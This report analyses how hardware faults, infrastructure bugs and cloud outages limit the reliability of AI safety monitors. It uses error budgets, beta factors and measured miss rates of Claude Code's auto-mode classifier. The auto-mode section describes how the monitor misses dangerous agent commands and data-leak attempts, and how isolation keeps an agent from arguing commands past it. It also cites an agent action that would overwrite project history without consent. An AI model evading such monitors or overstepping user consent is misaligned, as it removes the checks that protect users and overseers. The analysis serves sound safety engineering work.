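The companies that run AI agents also have the best evidence on how ordinary hardware fails. A plant with one workstation may never see a rare processor fault, but a company with a million processors sees such faults regularly. Most of the failures these companies notice are obvious because a program crashes or a machine restarts. Silent data corruption is rarer and harder to count. Google's *Silent Data Corruption*, a support page for cloud customers, uses the example of a processor that calculates 1 + 1 = 3 and may show no sign of the mistake unless the software checks for it.

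### How often processors err without a sign

In 2021, engineers at Meta described a data-processing job that kept losing files. They traced the losses to a single processor core that calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly but gave 0 for 1.1 to the power of 53, instead of about 156. The program used that result as a file size, so it treated the file as empty and left it out.

In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported a few faulty, or "mercurial", cores per several thousand machines at Google. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then studied more than one million processors at Alibaba Cloud and found that about 3.6 in every 10,000 were faulty.

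Newer counts are higher. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's fleet have, at some point in their lives, a manufacturing defect that the maker's tests missed. The industry expects 500 or fewer. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. The rate differs between computing platforms but has not clearly improved in newer ones. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, which it attributes to the increasing density of circuits in AI accelerators, the chips that run large models.

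| Source | What it covers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochschild and colleagues | Google's servers | Investigation of unexplained errors | A few faulty cores per several thousand machines |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 1 million processors | Tests across the fleet | About 360 faulty processors per million |
| Mitra and colleagues | 11 Google platforms, fleet size undisclosed | Long tests on suspect chips | About 1,000 per million, from 318 to 1,857 by platform |
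| Meta | Meta's servers, fleet size undisclosed | Periodic tests and analysis of program errors | About 1,000 per million devices |

The true rates may be higher, because a company can count only the defects its tests find. For comparison, chip makers aim for about 100 defective parts per million in commercial products and close to zero in chips for cars, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for processor researchers. These figures are targets, so they do not show that car chips actually have that many fewer defects.

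#### From defective chips to an error rate

A defective chip works correctly most of the time. In Google's tests, the median defective processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 51 days. For AI accelerators running training jobs, the median was 916,000, or about one every 45 days. If one accelerator in 1,000 is defective, the fleet's average is roughly:

0.001 × 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷ silent errors per hour

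Meta reported six silent corruptions during a 54-day training run on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 graphics processors (GPUs), according to the reference page *Silent data corruption*. Over 20.7 million GPU-hours, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour, similar to the estimate from Google's data but a third as large.

Both figures fall within the SIL 2 range, but neither would support a SIL 2 claim. The first is based on a median, and a few very bad chips could make the true average much higher. The second includes only the errors that Meta's engineers noticed.

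The errors are also less evenly spread than the average suggests. If 1,000 people each owned one accelerator, 999 would have a chip without this kind of defect. The other person's chip would make an error every six or seven weeks, perhaps on the same calculation each time.

This limits the harm the defects can do to a plant monitor that matters only in a rare emergency. Even if every defective chip gave a wrong verdict in every emergency, a defect rate of one chip in 1,000 would add only 0.001 to a single-chip monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD). It would add about 0.008 for a monitor that needs eight chips.

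A data-centre monitor gives far more verdicts. A million verdicts a day, each taking one second on one accelerator, would use about 278 chip-hours. At the average rate above, a silent error would affect a verdict about once every 11 years, and that verdict might still be right.

#### Loud failures

Loud failures are much more common than silent corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, cites Meta's figures for training on 16,000 GPUs. A hardware failure occurred about every 2.78 hours, an average of about one failure per GPU every five years. Silent corruption accounted for only about 1.4 per cent of these failures.

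If a repair takes a day, a monitor on one such GPU would be out of service about 0.05 per cent of the time, and a monitor on eight GPUs about 0.4 per cent. If a control layer halts agents when no verdict arrives, the outage delays their work. A plant alarm that fails silently gives no protection until someone notices the failure.

#### Whether early good service clears a chip

Running chips hard for a few weeks before relying on them can miss many defective ones. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters that had silently corrupted data, and only a quarter had shown the problem in tests before deployment. Another quarter showed it in the first two months, 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent after around a year. The GPUs' manufacturer suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU began to make errors,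 it usually made them more often over time.

Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs. Some failed only with certain programs, number formats or input values. When each GPU repeated the exact job that had exposed its fault, the error rate ranged from every time to about once in 100 million repeats.

The 23 GPUs are known cases, so they don't give a failure rate. But they are a reason to doubt any acceptance test that uses only general calculations. A better test would run the monitor itself on recorded emergencies and compare its outputs, number by number, with those from another machine.

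Large companies also keep testing after deployment. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance, and runs shorter tests alongside normal work that cover the fleet in days. According to Mitra and colleagues, Google's tests before deployment found only 12 per cent of the defective machines on one large platform. Later tests found another 29 per cent, analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49 per cent, and checks in the software that used the machines found 10 per cent. The owner of a single plant computer has no fleet to compare it with and would probably miss most of these defects.

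A good record with one chip model does not mean the next will be as reliable. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta added AMD GPUs to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA's, its engineers encountered new kinds of failure, including silent data corruption. As they resolved these problems, the rate of failed training jobs has fallen to less than half its peak.

### Why error-correcting memory misses these faults

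Servers usually have error-correcting memory, but it does not prevent all silent errors. When the processor stores a number, the memory calculates a few extra check bits. It recalculates them when the processor reads the number back, and a mismatch shows that something changed in storage. The memory can correct a single flipped bit and detect most larger errors.

Error-correcting memory cannot detect whether a number was already wrong when it was stored. Suppose an arithmetic unit calculates 6 × 7, but a fault flips one bit of the result and changes 42 to 46. The memory then generates check bits that match 46 and protects the wrong answer.

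*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) traces how a flipped bit can go undetected in NVIDIA's H100. The circuits that multiply and add have no check bits, so a flipped bit in a sum passes through the protected memory without raising an alarm. Later steps round the number, which makes the exact error impossible to recover. The arithmetic therefore has to be checked before the rounding, for example with sum checks for neural networks or coded processing.

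Other warning signs are missing. Zheng and colleagues found no link between silent errors and the number of memory errors, and the defective GPUs had normal temperatures and clock speeds.

It is also unsafe to assume that wrong answers will look absurd. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Some silent errors turned a result into infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the marker computers use for undefined results. Others only flipped some of the result's bits, which can leave a wrong number that looks ordinary.

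Even absurd results such as NaN ("not a number") need careful handling, because any comparison of size with NaN is false by the usual rules of computer arithmetic. A program instructed to "raise an alarm if the score is above 0.70" will therefore not raise an alarm if the score is NaN. If the instruction is "allow the action only if the score is 0.70 or below", the program will block the action.

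### What a wrong calculation does to a model

A wrong number inside a neural network does not always change its answer. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at scores above 0.70 and gives a dangerous action 0.95. The monitor still raises the alarm if a fault lowers that score to 0.90, but not if the fault lowers it to 0.60.

Researchers study such effects by fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a number and observing the result. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, built a tool for doing this in language models. The user chooses a model, a task, a place in the network and a moment in the calculation. The tool flips bits in either a learned number or an intermediate result, then compares the model's final answer with one from a run without the fault. The researchers tested three open models on 13 tasks, including reasoning, mathematics and writing code.

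The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In the 16-bit format that many models use, flipping the lowest bit changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent (the part that sets the number's scale) changes it to 32,768. Huang and colleagues found that a few exponent bits cause most of the severe damage in this format.

The effect of a fault also depends on where in the model it occurs. The models often recovered from faults in their early layers. Layers that expand the data into a larger set of numbers reduced errors, while layers that compress it amplified them.

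The model was most vulnerable to faults while reading its input and while producing its first token, which is a word or part of a word. A chatbot that gets its first word wrong may still reach a good answer later, but a monitor that replies only "safe" or "unsafe" gives its whole verdict in that word. Huang and colleagues propose producing the first token twice and comparing the results, which would take little extra computation because the model does not have to read the input again. This would help catch an error made while producing a one-word verdict, but not one caused by a fault that had already corrupted the model's stored record of the input.

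Even a model with millions of weights may fail because of one flipped bit, though it may tolerate a vast number of others. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model, by flipping each bit of its main weights with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or about 200,000 bits per trial. The model occasionally collapsed, and in some of those cases the researchers could reproduce the collapse by flipping a single bit.

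Most such experiments inject simpler faults than those in real hardware. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes a more realistic tool, which corrupts the results of individual GPU instructions and can inject several faults in one run. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors in the gate-level simulation, so error rates from experiments that flip one bit at a time may not apply to a real defective chip.

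#### A test on classifiers that act as monitors

The closest test of a monitor is *Silent Blindness* (2026), which examines hardware malware detectors. These are small classifiers that use a processor's activity counters to flag programs that behave suspiciously. The researchers simulated two kinds of fault in 140 versions of these detectors, including decision trees, rule sets and small neural networks. In one kind, a decision was stuck on one answer, and in the other, a bit was flipped in a learned number.

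The consequences of a fault depended on which kind of circuit the classifier used most. A decision tree mainly compares numbers with thresholds, while a neural network mainly multiplies and adds. Suppose a tree checks whether a pressure is above a limit. If the result sticks at "no", the tree sends every high-pressure event down the wrong branch, whatever the other sensors show.

A random forest like the one at Purdue has some protection because the other trees can outvote a single bad one. However, the malware detectors are circuits of a few thousand parts at most, while the plant monitor is a program on a general-purpose processor, where one faulty arithmetic unit could affect every tree. The experiment is a good model for testing a plant monitor but doesn't provide the monitor's failure rate.

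### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

A platform can also give wrong answers when all its chips are working correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 while the servers kept answering.

From 5 August, the first bug sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers raised that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The system tended to send a user's later requests to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none.

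The second bug was a configuration error on servers with Google's AI chips (TPUs). It sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai characters.

The third came from a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. The software chose each next word using a fast, approximate search for the most probable candidates. A compiler bug made this search return completely wrong results for some models when they handled certain numbers of requests at once. An older workaround had concealed the problem until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

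The postmortem concerns answers to customers and reports no effect on safety monitors, but a monitor on the same servers would have been exposed to the same bugs. If the monitor assigned a probability of 0.9 to "unsafe" and 0.1 to "safe", and the software dropped the most probable word, the monitor would answer "safe".

Bugs of this kind can affect far more verdicts than defective chips do. At the fleet average estimated above, a silent hardware error would affect about one in four billion one-second verdicts, whereas the routing bug affected one in 125 requests even at the start. Many of those answers were probably still usable, but the difference is too large for that to change the comparison.

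Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Customers' complaints led to the investigation, and Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on the live system. A monitor has no customers to complain about missed alarms, so its owner has to look for such bugs, for instance by feeding known dangerous cases into the live monitor. If a bug makes the monitor miss 0.8 per cent of these cases, the owner needs about 375 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss.

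### Qualification and survivability in nuclear accidents

All these records come from machines with steady power and cooling. The nuclear industry uses two standards of proof for equipment that must work in much worse conditions. Equipment that must work in a design basis accident goes through the full qualification sequence of ageing, shaking and steam. For severe accidents, which go beyond the design basis and badly damage the reactor's core, the industry accepts a weaker standard called survivability.

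The American policy dates from the early 1990s. In a 1993 paper, SECY-93-087, NRC staff proposed that equipment provided only for severe accidents need not meet the environmental qualification rule, the Appendix B quality requirements or the usual redundancy requirements. The designer must instead give reasonable assurance that the equipment will work in severe accident conditions for as long as people need it.

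Engineers can do this with existing test results and a calculation. For example, hydrogen from a damaged core may burn and heat the surrounding gas to several hundred degrees for a short time, but a heavy instrument warms up slowly:

instrument temperature = T₀ + (T₁ − T₀) × [1 − exp(−t ÷ τ)]

Here T₀ is the instrument's starting temperature, T₁ is the gas temperature, t is the duration of the fire, and τ is a time constant that describes how slowly the instrument heats up. Suppose the gas is at 400 °C for one minute, and the instrument starts at 60 °C and has a time constant of ten minutes. The instrument reaches only about 92 °C. If it has already passed a steam test at 150 °C, engineers have a good argument that it will survive the fire.

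An owner who wants an AI monitor to help the crew after core damage could use the same kind of argument, which requires much less than full qualification. They would still have to say what conditions the computer will face, how long it must work, and why it should last that long, and they could not establish any of this from a record of good service in a cool room.

### What instruments did at Three Mile Island and Fukushima

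On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours. The valve's lamp went out when the control system sent the signal to close, whether or not the valve closed. The operators took the unlit lamp to mean that the valve had closed.

Another gauge showed plenty of water in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. The reading was roughly right, but steam was forming in the rest of the system and pushing water into the tank. The plant had no gauge for the water level around the core, and the operators cut back the emergency water supply.

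The plant also had 52 temperature sensors just above the core. Its computer printed question marks for any reading above 700 °F (371 °C), because nobody had expected to need higher readings. When technicians measured the sensors' voltages by hand, some corresponded to temperatures above 2,000 °F (about 1,100 °C). Others were implausibly low, and the staff dismissed the whole set as unreliable.

During the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the computer's alarm printer fell more than two and a half hours behind and jammed at one point. The computer was never exposed to steam or dangerous radiation, and the printer had coped with normal operation. It failed because the emergency produced far more work than an ordinary day. The same could happen to an AI monitor on a computer with little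 spare capacity.

Loss of power was the first problem at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. The tsunami flooded switchboards and batteries, and the control room for Units 1 and 2 lost nearly all its readings. Workers collected batteries, some from cars, and wired them to the most important instruments.

That evening the water gauge at Unit 1 started giving readings again and showed water about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. According to later analysis by TEPCO, the plant's owner, the water had fallen below the top of the fuel about three hours earlier, and by then the fuel was being damaged.

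The gauge worked by comparing the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a reference column, a pipe that should always be full. The heat of the accident boiled water out of the column, and every metre lost made the reactor's water level look about a metre higher than it was. In May 2011, after workers had recalibrated the gauge, TEPCO found that the water was more than five metres below the top of the fuel.

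Even an AI monitor that worked perfectly would have received the same false reading. It might have detected the conflict between rising radiation in the building and a water level that looked safe, but only if its developers had trained it on such conflicts or added a rule for them. Decades of correct readings gave no evidence of how the gauge would behave in this accident, because the reference column had never boiled before.

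### Radiation tests of AI chips

The most demanding published tests of AI chips come from companies and agencies that want to use them in space. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for data centres on satellites, in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They put an ordinary data-centre chip (a Trillium TPU) and its AMD host computer in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while the chip ran memory tests, calculations and a complete language-model workload.

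The planned orbit would expose a well-shielded chip to about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation energy.) The right-hand column applies that annual dose to the test results.

| Event | Dose in the test | What it means in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | One per 14 to 20 rad | About 9 a year |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | One per 44 rad | 3 or 4 a year |
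| Crash caused by the host's memory | One per 400 rad | One in 2.7 years |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | One per 450 rad | One in 3 years |
| Crash of the TPU | One per 5,000 rad | One in 33 years |
| First lasting irregularities in the TPU's main memory | After 2,000 rad | After 13 years |
| Permanent failure from accumulated dose | None up to 15,000 rad | None in 100 years |

The TPU withstood much more than its five-year mission requires, although only one chip was tested to the highest dose. The host computer crashed far more easily, so testing only the TPU would have missed the weaker part of the machine.

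Silent errors outnumbered detected ones by about two to one, whereas in Meta's training run on the ground, known silent errors were only about 1.4 per cent of failures. A healthy TPU in orbit would produce silent errors about as often as the median defective accelerator in Google's data centres. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate this rate at roughly one error per three million answers, for a chip that gives one answer a second, and consider it probably acceptable for running a model. It may be acceptable for a chatbot, but a monitor's owner would first have to find out how many of the errors change a verdict.

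Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 to test the hardware in orbit, according to *Project Suncatcher*. NASA (2024) exposed the SAKURA-I, a commercial AI accelerator made by EdgeCortix, to 200 MeV protons, partly to develop a standard way of testing such devices.

Radiation-hardened chips are available, but they are several generations behind commercial ones, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out as too expensive for large AI workloads in orbit. The survey *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) suggests using hardened parts for the functions that need the most assurance and commercial chips, protected by checks and redundancy, for the heavy computing. Designers on the ground divide the work the same way when they put a small safety island beside a large processor.

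#### From orbit to the control room

The doses at which the chip wore out are also a rough guide for chips used on the ground. American rules limit control-room staff to 5 rem in an accident, which is about 5 rad for gamma rays. The TPU's memory began to show irregularities at 400 times that dose, so radiation is unlikely to wear out the monitor's chip if people can stay in the room.

Equipment near the reactor may have to withstand 100 million rad to qualify for use. That is almost 7,000 times the highest dose in Google's test, so the test doesn't support putting an ordinary AI computer there.

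The rate of silent errors in the proton beam does not apply to a reactor accident or an ordinary data centre. A fast proton can knock enough charge loose in one spot to flip a bit, but the gamma rays that make up much of the radiation in a reactor accident spread their energy more evenly and rarely do this. In an ordinary data centre, the manufacturing defects that Google and Meta found are a much bigger source of silent errors than radiation. Meta estimates the rate of radiation-type bit flips at about one fault per million devices, a thousandth of its rate for silent corruption.

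### Heat, power and electromagnetic pulses

Heat and power disturbances are more likely than radiation to reach a monitor on the ground. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) tested a small commercial USB accelerator by firing single electromagnetic pulses at it and comparing its outputs with the correct ones.

In some trials, a pulse left the device running but giving wrong answers until someone reloaded the model. This could happen even while the device was idle with a model in its memory, so checking the model only when it loads is not enough. One pulse during a thunderstorm could in principle disable a monitor for months without any visible sign.

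The experiment doesn't show how likely that is, because the researchers aimed the pulses at the device to cause faults, and a plant computer in a metal cabinet has much better protection. Even so, the owner can easily check for such faults by running known-answer tests on the monitor, as a safety island does, and can reload the model if an answer changes.

A computer that overheats usually slows down and then switches itself off. On 19 July 2022, when temperatures in London reached about 40 °C, several redundant cooling systems failed together at a Google data centre, and the company shut down part of the site to protect the machines. A monitor there would have stopped, along with any spare copy in the same building.

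Moderate heat may be more dangerous to a monitor than extreme heat because the computer keeps running. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), from Meta, reports that temperature changes and chip age both bring out silent errors. A defect that never causes errors at 25 °C could therefore cause them when the monitor is needed, such as during an accident that disables the air conditioning and lets the room reach 45 °C.

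The fleet studies do not give a formula for how much the error rate rises with each degree, so an owner can't use a computer's good record in a cool room to calculate how reliable it would be in a hot one. The owner can instead test the actual computer in a heated chamber, running recorded plant emergencies on it at full load and comparing every answer with a cool machine's. This would cost far less than a steam test and would also show whether the hot computer still gives its verdicts on time.

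## What limits a monitor: the platform, shared failures or the model

A more reliable computer can prevent only those AI monitor failures that the old computer was causing. Engineers can work out what share of failures the computer causes with an error budget, which lists the ways a safety function can fail and how much each contributes.

### An error budget for a monitor

To catch a dangerous event, the platform has to be running and the model has to recognise the event. If the two fail independently:

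chance of failure = 1 − (1 − miss rate) × (1 − downtime)

Suppose the model misses 5 per cent of dangerous events and the platform is down 0.1 per cent of the time, or almost nine hours a year. The monitor then misses about 5.1 per cent of dangerous events (1 − 0.95 × 0.999). A perfect platform would reduce that to 5 per cent, so the owner would gain almost nothing by qualifying the computer. For a monitor on one chip, silent data corruption at the defect rates found at Google and Meta would add only about 0.1 percentage points.

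The platform matters much more if the model is very good. If its miss rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the monitor fails in about 0.2 per cent of demands, and the platform causes half of those failures. A platform that never failed would then double the risk reduction factor from 500 to 1,000.

It also matters if the emergency itself can stop the computer. Suppose one emergency in ten takes the platform down, for example by cutting its power. With a 5 per cent miss rate, the chance of failure becomes:

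0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

The risk reduction factor falls from 20 to about 7. The problem would not show up in uptime records. If the plant has an emergency every ten years and one in ten emergencies causes a day-long outage, the monitor is down for one day in a century, or 0.003 per cent of the time.

If the model misses 5 per cent of emergencies while the platform is working, the platform and the model contribute equally to missed emergencies when about one emergency in 21 disables the platform. An owner deciding whether to qualify a computer therefore needs an estimate of that share more than a general failure rate.

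### Measured miss rates

Some of the most detailed public results for a working monitor come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", which became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, a language model called the classifier approves or blocks the command instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. With only 52 cases, the true rate for such actions could be from about 8 to 30 per cent.

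In a later, larger test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier missed 116 of these commands (11 per cent), while the testers approved 910 (86 per cent).

Some monitors work without a language model. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a small rule-checking program that monitored a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. One rule required the detector to keep its confidence above 80 per cent for any pedestrian within 30 metres in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the detector broke the rule without warning 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

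The table puts these results into the error budget, with the same assumed downtime of 0.1 per cent.

| Monitor and test | Events missed | Chance of failure with downtime | Risk reduction factor on a perfect platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, artificial data leaks | 5.7% | 5.8% | 18 |
| Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor | 6.5% | 6.5% | 16 |
| Auto mode, planted dangerous commands | 11.0% | 11.1% | 9 |
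| Auto mode, real dangerous actions | 17% | 17.1% | 6 |

The assumed 5 per cent was therefore slightly generous, and in the last two rows the monitor would fall short of SIL 1 even on a perfect platform.

The causes of the misses support the same conclusion. In most of the cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes but had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The pedestrian monitor missed two people because the detector had labelled them as other objects, such as a statue, and the rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule against such mislabelling, but applying it requires knowing that the object really is a pedestrian. The simulator provides this information, whereas a real car would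 need another sensor to get it.

Miss rates also depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which the instructions were often ambiguous. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81 per cent. The published percentages imply that about 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, because simpler rules had already allowed them. This evidence is second-hand, and another Claude model did much of the labelling, so the exact rate deserves little weight. The result still shows why a miss rate should cover the whole function, including the rules that decide which actions the monitor checks.

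### The beta factor

A second monitor could in principle make up for a high miss rate. If two monitors each miss 5 per cent of events independently, and either can stop the action, both miss only 0.25 per cent of events (0.05 × 0.05).

Engineers allow for shared failures with the beta factor (β), the share of one unit's failures that hit the redundant units at the same time. If each monitor fails with probability p:

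chance that both fail = [(1 − β) × p]² + β × p

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared ones. With p = 0.05, the results are:

| Beta factor | Chance that both fail | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 142 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 39 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

At a beta factor of 0.1, shared failures already account for more than two thirds of the total chance of failure. A third monitor would reduce that chance only from 0.70 to 0.51 per cent, because the shared failures would affect it too.

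The right beta factor depends on the kind of failure. Two servers in separate buildings may rarely break together, so a small value suits hardware failures. But if both run the same model on the same input, the value for errors of judgement may be close to 1, and the second copy would barely reduce the 5 per cent.

Different monitors can share weaknesses too. In the study with planted commands, Anthropic counted 800 commands that the classifier blocked and the person approved, and only six that the person blocked and the classifier allowed. From these counts, the whole result can be reconstructed:

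| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught 14.6 per cent of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed. If people and the classifier had erred independently, people would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both. Adding this human check would have cut the miss rate from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent.

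Frequent prompts help explain why these people reviewed poorly. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and the testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A person who sees a few well-explained alarms should do much better. Anthropic sells auto mode and designed the comparison, but the joint counts are useful whatever its motives, and other developers could easily publish their own.

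#### Two checks that must agree

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass is told to block when in doubt, and a slower second pass reviews whatever the first flagged. An action is stopped only if both passes flag it, so the classifier, like OpenAI's staged monitors, can miss a dangerous case at either stage.

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
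| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Real dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second pass prevents about 810 needless blocks, but with it the classifier misses two to three times as many dangerous actions. The two passes are not independent, because they use the same model and nearly the same prompt.

Anthropic separates the classifier from the agent it checks. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to get a command approved, and a web page that hijacks the agent cannot reach the classifier directly. This removes one shared cause of failure but leaves the classifier with less information. If the agent cancels a job by number, for instance, the classifier cannot check where the number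 came from.

### Updates and outages that hit many systems at once

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for monitoring computers for attacks. The update made Falcon crash the Windows machines it was protecting. The program that read the update tried to read 21 input values but received only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company had no test for an update that required a specific value in the 21st field.

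Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. For a pair of redundant servers that both installed the update, the beta factor was close to 1. Someone had to repair each machine by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

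The CrowdStrike outage affected alarms and emergency services. *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that calls to 911, the US emergency number, did not get through in Middletown, Ohio, and that the outage reportedly affected alarms in Ocean City, Maryland, that call the fire department automatically. Dispatchers in Phoenix and Portland could still answer calls but had to work without their computer systems. New Hampshire lost its 911 service, switched to backup systems and restored the main system by about 4 a.m., according to *New Hampshire 911 Determines Cause of Outage* (New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications, 2024).

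Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 American hospitals for *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* and found disruptions at 759. The systems that went down included fetal monitors and cardiac telemetry, which lets staff follow patients' hearts from a distance. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. The scans could not show whether hospital staff had found a way around the problem.

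#### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a different kind of shared failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that keeps the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database, up to date. Three copies of this software ran independently in separate zones to guard against local failures. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses, and none of the copies could repair the damage.

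The database's addresses came back after about two and a half hours, but the knock-on effects lasted about 14.5 hours in total. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or dead air. Servers that were already running kept running, so a self-contained monitor could have continued. A monitor that stored its data in DynamoDB or needed to start new servers would have been disrupted. Some users of a data-analysis service lost access in every region because a defect made it depend on a login system in Virginia, so a backup in another region is not necessarily independent.

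#### Outages in 2026

Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites an outage tracker that counted 18 major cloud outages between January and 10 November 2026. The table includes some of these and a Microsoft outage later in November.

| Date in 2026 | Service | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 March | AWS, United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Drone strikes | Unresolved on 10 November |
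| 7–8 May | AWS, Northern Virginia | Overheating and loss of power | 21.5 hours until most services recovered |
| 29–30 May | Microsoft Azure, western United States | Lightning disturbed the power and affected cooling | 22 hours |
| 19–20 October | Google Cloud, London | Power cut, then a controller fault that kept the generators from taking over | 6 hours |
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365 | "Server issues" | Over 12 hours |

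British police forces could not receive online crime reports during Microsoft's November outage. Hundreds of Americans also reported trouble reaching 911 that day, but nobody has shown that the outage caused it. Cybernews' *911 outage has people fearing the worst* (2026) quotes a Florida sheriff's office whose emergency centre was working normally.

A monitor also depends on the network that carries its alarms. Santucci's *Verizon outage warns of looming future danger* describes a failure of Verizon's mobile network in January 2026 that lasted almost ten hours and affected more than 1.5 million customers. If a monitor relied on that network to alert an on-call engineer, the outage could have blocked the alert even while the monitor's own servers were working.

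Averaged over a year, such outages add little to a monitor's error rate. Fourteen and a half hours is 0.17 per cent of a year and 22 hours is 0.25 per cent, compared with measured miss rates of 6 to 17 per cent. But the average understates the risk when the outage and the emergency have the same cause. Lightning, for example, can strike the power supplies of both a plant and the data centre that monitors it. The drone strikes damaged buildings, cut power and led to water damage from firefighting, according to AWS statements in Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). They also disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that this defeated standard backup plans, which spread copies across zones. A local plant that depended on those zones could have lost its monitor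 when an attack was most likely to damage the plant.

### When the monitor stops answering

If a monitor goes silent, the control layer can fail open, which lets the watched system carry on, or fail closed, which stops it.

If the system fails closed, meaning that it stops whenever the monitor does, platform outages no longer count as missed emergencies. In the example where one emergency in ten takes the platform down, this cuts the chance of failure from 14.5 per cent to about 5 per cent without qualifying the computer. It works only if stopping is safe and the control layer itself survives. Control layers can fail too. In London, for example, a faulty controller kept the backup generators from taking over.

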